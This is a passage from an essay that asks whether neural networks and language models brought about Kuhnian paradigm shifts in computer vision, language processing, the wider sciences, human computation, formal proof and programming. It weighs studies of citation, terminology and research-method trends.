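In the sixteen months before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, neural networks from Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland had won four other vision contests, with much less effect. Dotan and Milli think the size of ImageNet made the difference. In 2010 the main rival contest, PASCAL VOC, had 19,737 pictures in 20 categories, while ImageNet had about 1.46 million. The AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes a network with 60 million adjustable parameters, which took a lot of data and computing to train. Other researchers concluded that still larger networks and datasets would solve other problems too. By 2014 nearly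 all the entries in the ImageNet contest were neural networks.

### How far researchers moved

Hand-designed features largely disappeared from leading vision research. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* complains that it became difficult to publish anything unrelated to neural networks and that courses often leave out the older techniques, both of which Kuhn would have expected.

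Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, tried to measure how individual researchers responded. They followed 5,359 people until 2022, all of whom had published at one or both of two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. For each year, they used a program to score how similar the text of a person's new papers was to that of their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. After 2013, researchers who scored ten points higher published slightly more papers, but those papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations. The difference in citation rank was close to zero for the first three years and then grew. People who had published a lot were the slowest to change.

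These results fit a field that was changing what it rewarded, but the effect is small. When Bao and colleagues matched similar researchers and compared their whole careers after 2013, citations differed by about one percentile point, which could have been due to chance. Most of the researchers also stayed in the middle of the scale, changing only part of their work. The measure can't distinguish researchers who used neural networks to study an old problem from those who changed problems, so it doesn't show what researchers gave up when they moved.

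### What the sceptics stopped asking for

Before 2012, most vision researchers did not think neural networks could compete with their own designs. One sceptic told Hinton that vision researchers would be convinced only by results on the real-world pictures they used themselves. Hinton's team produced such results, which suggests that the two sides agreed on what counted as success.

The sceptics still asked whether networks could also find where an object is in a picture, and whether other laboratories would get the same results. Experiments settled both questions within about two years. But the sceptics had also asked for a guarantee like that of support vector machines, whose training leads to the best possible solution for the chosen examples and settings. Training a neural network may stop at a solution that is only better than those close to it, and nobody could prove that it would be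 good enough. Researchers never got a general proof, but they saw that the networks worked, left the explanation to theorists and carried on. Their willingness to do so is the best evidence that standards changed in computer vision, much as they had when physicists stopped asking for a mechanism behind Newton's gravity.

Dotan and Milli argue more broadly that the success of neural networks encouraged researchers to judge methods under the conditions that suited neural networks. Those conditions can determine which method looks better. In an invented example, one method labels 70 per cent of pictures correctly after training on a thousand examples and 80 per cent after a million, while another rises from 50 to 95 per cent. The second method is better only for people who have a million examples and can afford to use them. Dotan and Milli cite an estimate that after 2012 the computing used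 to train leading systems doubled about every three and a half months, instead of every two years. At the faster rate, it grows more than a hundredfold in two years.

Researchers have changed their view of how much it is reasonable to spend, but this does not mean that the ImageNet contest was unfair to older methods. A network trained on ImageNet could be adapted to smaller collections of pictures, and by 2014 networks were also beating the older methods at finding objects in PASCAL VOC.

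There is much less evidence that concepts changed. The word "feature" once meant something a researcher designed and came to mean something a network learns, but both sides could explain the difference. Dotan and Milli claim only that the standards were incommensurable. They note that a type of model is not a theory of the world, so its supporters have less need of a special language. Andreas Kriegler goes further in *Paradigmatic Revolutions in Computer Vision*, arguing that deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, cannot fully be a paradigm for the field in Kuhn's sense. Vision research is therefore a borderline case, though a strong one, because researchers replaced their methods and dropped an old requirement.

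### Language processing had changed its standards already

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 26 researchers in language processing about how their field had changed. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2022 and May 2023. About two thirds of the researchers worked at universities, and most were in North America. All had at least three publications, so the sample left out people who had given up early. Gururaja and colleagues checked the researchers' recollections against citations and word use in the field's main archive.

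The oldest researchers interviewed remembered a small community that judged a system by watching it do something new. This changed after 1993, when the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked, gave researchers a common test. From about 2001, DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted new scores every year. Some interviewees regretted this because the agency stopped paying for ideas that did not do well immediately. Others said that scores had helped researchers compare methods and drop elegant ones that worked badly.

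Language researchers were already putting benchmark scores ahead of explanation when they moved from grammars to statistics, well before neural networks took over. The same standard had counted against neural networks, which attracted little funding while their scores were poor. When the scores improved, researchers could adopt neural networks without changing how they judged a system. The earlier move to statistics is therefore the better candidate for a change of standards. One person described colleagues from linguistics who had left the field because they felt alienated by its focus on machine learning.

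Before pretrained models, researchers usually trained a separate program for each task, such as translating or judging whether a review was favourable. Google's BERT, released in 2018, first learned from a large amount of ordinary text by guessing missing words, and researchers then trained it a little more for the task they wanted. In 2021, 46.7 per cent of papers in the archive cited BERT. Later models needed only a written instruction, called a prompt, so people with no background in computer science could build useful programs with them.

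Many of those interviewed called each such change a "paradigm shift", and said one came every few years. Each began with a rush of papers applying the new method widely. One researcher compared the rush after BERT to the period after AlexNet, when every other paper seemed to adapt an ImageNet network to new data. When the easy results ran out, people studied the method's faults until somebody found a new method. As Gururaja and colleagues point out, this use of the term often differs from what Kuhn meant. The pattern looks more like a series of new exemplars within one framework.

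People also disagreed about that framework. Some thought making models larger was a reliable recipe with little left to discover, while others thought it produced surprising new abilities. Kiasari describes a related split among deep-learning researchers over whether to rely on scale or build more assumptions into a model's design. Neither disagreement rules out a shared framework.

The term "language model" has remained in use through all these changes. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) examined 7,650 conference papers and found that the share mentioning the term rose from 35 per cent in mid-2020 to 84 per cent at the end of 2023. By then the average paper used it about 27 times, compared with the roughly 10 expected from the growth in the number of papers on the subject. Papers did not name more individual models, however, so authors were making more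 statements about language models in general while the models they had in mind kept changing.

The new use of "language model" is evidence of a change in concepts, but a smaller change than the one "planet" went through in the Copernican revolution. In older speech-recognition systems, a language model was a component that estimated which of two similar-sounding phrases was more likely. An engineer who worked on one would have found the sentence "The language model wrote the program" puzzling, but would soon have understood it, because today's models still work by estimating which words are likely to come next. Language processing is a weaker case than vision for calling the change to neural networks a paradigm shift.

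### Readable rules in other sciences

The clearest loss is the ability to see how a system reaches its answer. Doctors could correct a faulty rule in the medical program MYCIN, but a network with 60 million weights has no such rules.

Méndez Isla and colleagues looked for the same loss across science. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 1990 to 2025 for 255 techniques and found 4.9 million papers. They classed some techniques, such as logistic regression, as tools for understanding a cause and others, such as neural networks, as tools for prediction. Logistic regression might show that each extra ten years of age multiplies the odds of a disease by 1.5, a result that a doctor can examine and dispute.

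Since about 2015, the number of papers on deep learning has grown faster than the literature as a whole in every area of science. In the health and social sciences, the number using traditional regression has grown more slowly than the literature. Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that prediction is displacing explanation in fields where explanation used to be required. They describe a further loss since 2022, as researchers have begun to use commercial language models. Researchers who use these models control only the prompt, whereas they could at least report how they trained a network of their own.

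"Displacing" seems too strong for these figures. Logistic regression was still the most common of the 255 techniques over the whole period, and slow growth doesn't mean a technique was abandoned. The study also classified techniques rather than their uses, and a hospital may use logistic regression purely to predict. In most of these fields, neural networks look more like what Humphreys called an emplacement revolution.

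Claims about language models and science as a whole are even less certain. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes a system of AI agents for doing research, suggests that language models could catalyse a Kuhnian shift by taking over tasks that people once thought only humans could do. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked for signs of a shift in about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that many long-running trends in scientists' language, methods and collaboration did not change after 2022. Three years is a short time for such trends to change, so this is evidence that a revolution has not yet happened, but not that one won't happen later.

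### A field that diagnosed its own crisis

Human computation is the study of how to divide work among many people, often strangers paid over the internet. Such workers labelled many of the pictures that early vision systems learned from. Language models can now do some of this work, and the workers may be using them to do it.

In *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?*, Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio (2025) applied Kuhn's stages to their own field, human computation. They used a program to turn the titles of the 250 papers published at the field's main conference from 2013 to 2024 into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for titles with similar meanings. They then measured how far the average moved from year to year. They expected a revolution to appear as a sudden jump, but found only a gradual drift that began around 2018, about four years before ChatGPT. Papers moved away from managing workers and checking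 their answers towards explaining AI systems and helping people make decisions with them. Oppenlaender and colleagues concluded that the field may have entered a crisis but has not had a paradigm shift.

Their conclusion is reasonable, but the absence of a jump is poor evidence for it, since Kuhn's revolutions could take decades. Titles are also better evidence of a field's topics than of its standards. As Oppenlaender and colleagues acknowledge, researchers can replace their methods while studying the same topics. The better evidence is that some people now doubt that certain tasks need human beings, an assumption the whole field relied on. Most other episodes in computing involved no such doubt. But the field has not yet agreed on a replacement, and it may simply merge with its neighbours.

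### Proofs that a computer can check

Neural networks have not completely replaced the older tradition of AI, whose formal logic is still in use. That tradition goes back to the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems by applying explicit rules to symbols. When language models produced proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026, they often did so in formal systems such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step.

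Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The model has to state this in Lean's exact language and give the steps: one number is 2*m*, the other is 2*n*, and their sum is 2(*m* + *n*), which is even. A small checking program confirms that each step follows from the definitions and the rules of arithmetic. If the model writes 2*mn* for the sum, the checker rejects it and the model can try again. The proof can be checked even if nobody can follow how the model found it.

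Someone defending the replacement claim could answer that logic is now only a tool, as Newton's mechanics is for engineers. Writing the rules that guide the search for a proof was the hard part of the older programs, and a network now guides the search instead. This is a good point about the search, but researchers are still developing formal systems and their libraries of proved theorems, and a model's proof counts only if it passes the checker. The standard of success is also old, since a proof that is only probably right does not pass.

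Neural networks can fairly be said to have replaced hand-designed features in vision, but not logic in AI. In mathematics, combining neural networks with logic even avoids part of the loss of transparency, because people can inspect each step of the result. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, and programmers who use language models have the same problem.

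### Whether the standard for a program has changed

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, made an early version of the claim about programming in 2017. He called neural networks "Software 2.0", because people would supply examples of the behaviour they wanted instead of writing instructions. Language models have since changed programming in a different way, by writing ordinary programs. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By late 2026 models were writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. These companies are not typical, and the share of code a model writes can overstate its share of the work, since it may write thousands of routine lines after a person has made the few decisions that matter.

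A developer now often describes a task in ordinary language and adds standing instructions about the project. A language model edits the program, runs the tests, corrects what fails and proposes the result. A person may then read the new code or only try it out.

The difference matters when a description has more than one meaning. Suppose a developer asks for a program that refuses overdrafts. One program might refuse any withdrawal larger than the current balance. Another might add up the day's changes and refuse them only if the final balance is negative. If an account starts with 20 and the customer deposits 50 and then withdraws 30, both programs end with 40. If the withdrawal comes first, the first program refuses it and ends with 70, while the second allows it and ends with 40. A developer who tested only the first order would accept either program, but one who read the code would probably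 notice which rule it followed.

The case for a changed standard is that some developers no longer require anyone to understand a program. In February 2025 Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for accepting a model's changes without reading them. For people who work this way, a program is acceptable if it behaves well when they try it. They have dropped a requirement, as vision researchers did when they stopped asking for a guarantee. Their problems also change, from writing instructions to describing what they want and devising tests that would expose a mistake. But when the program fails, there may be nobody who knows how it works.

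Language models have not changed most of what people expect of a program. It should still give correct results, run fast enough, be secure and be easy to change. Models write in existing programming languages and in the styles that Floyd called paradigms, and developers run the same kinds of tests as before. Programmers stopped reading machine code long ago, once they trusted the compilers that produced it, which shows that they can hand over part of the writing without changing their idea of a good program. The comparison is imperfect, because a compiler translates instructions whose meaning is exact, whereas a model works from ordinary sentences, which can be ambiguous.

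Programmers who still review what a model writes have changed only the source of their code. Those who don't may also have changed the standard for accepting it, though many of them are making small programs for their own use, which never had to meet professional standards. It is too early to say whether programmers will keep reviewing the code in programs that have to last. Developers began handing whole tasks to models on a large scale only in about 2025, so few of the resulting programs have needed years of repairs, and hardly any programmers have learned the trade entirely in this way. Models may also greatly reduce the work of proving that a program meets its specification, which has usually been too much work outside a few critical systems. If employers began to reject programs without such a proof, that would be a clearer change of standards than any so far.
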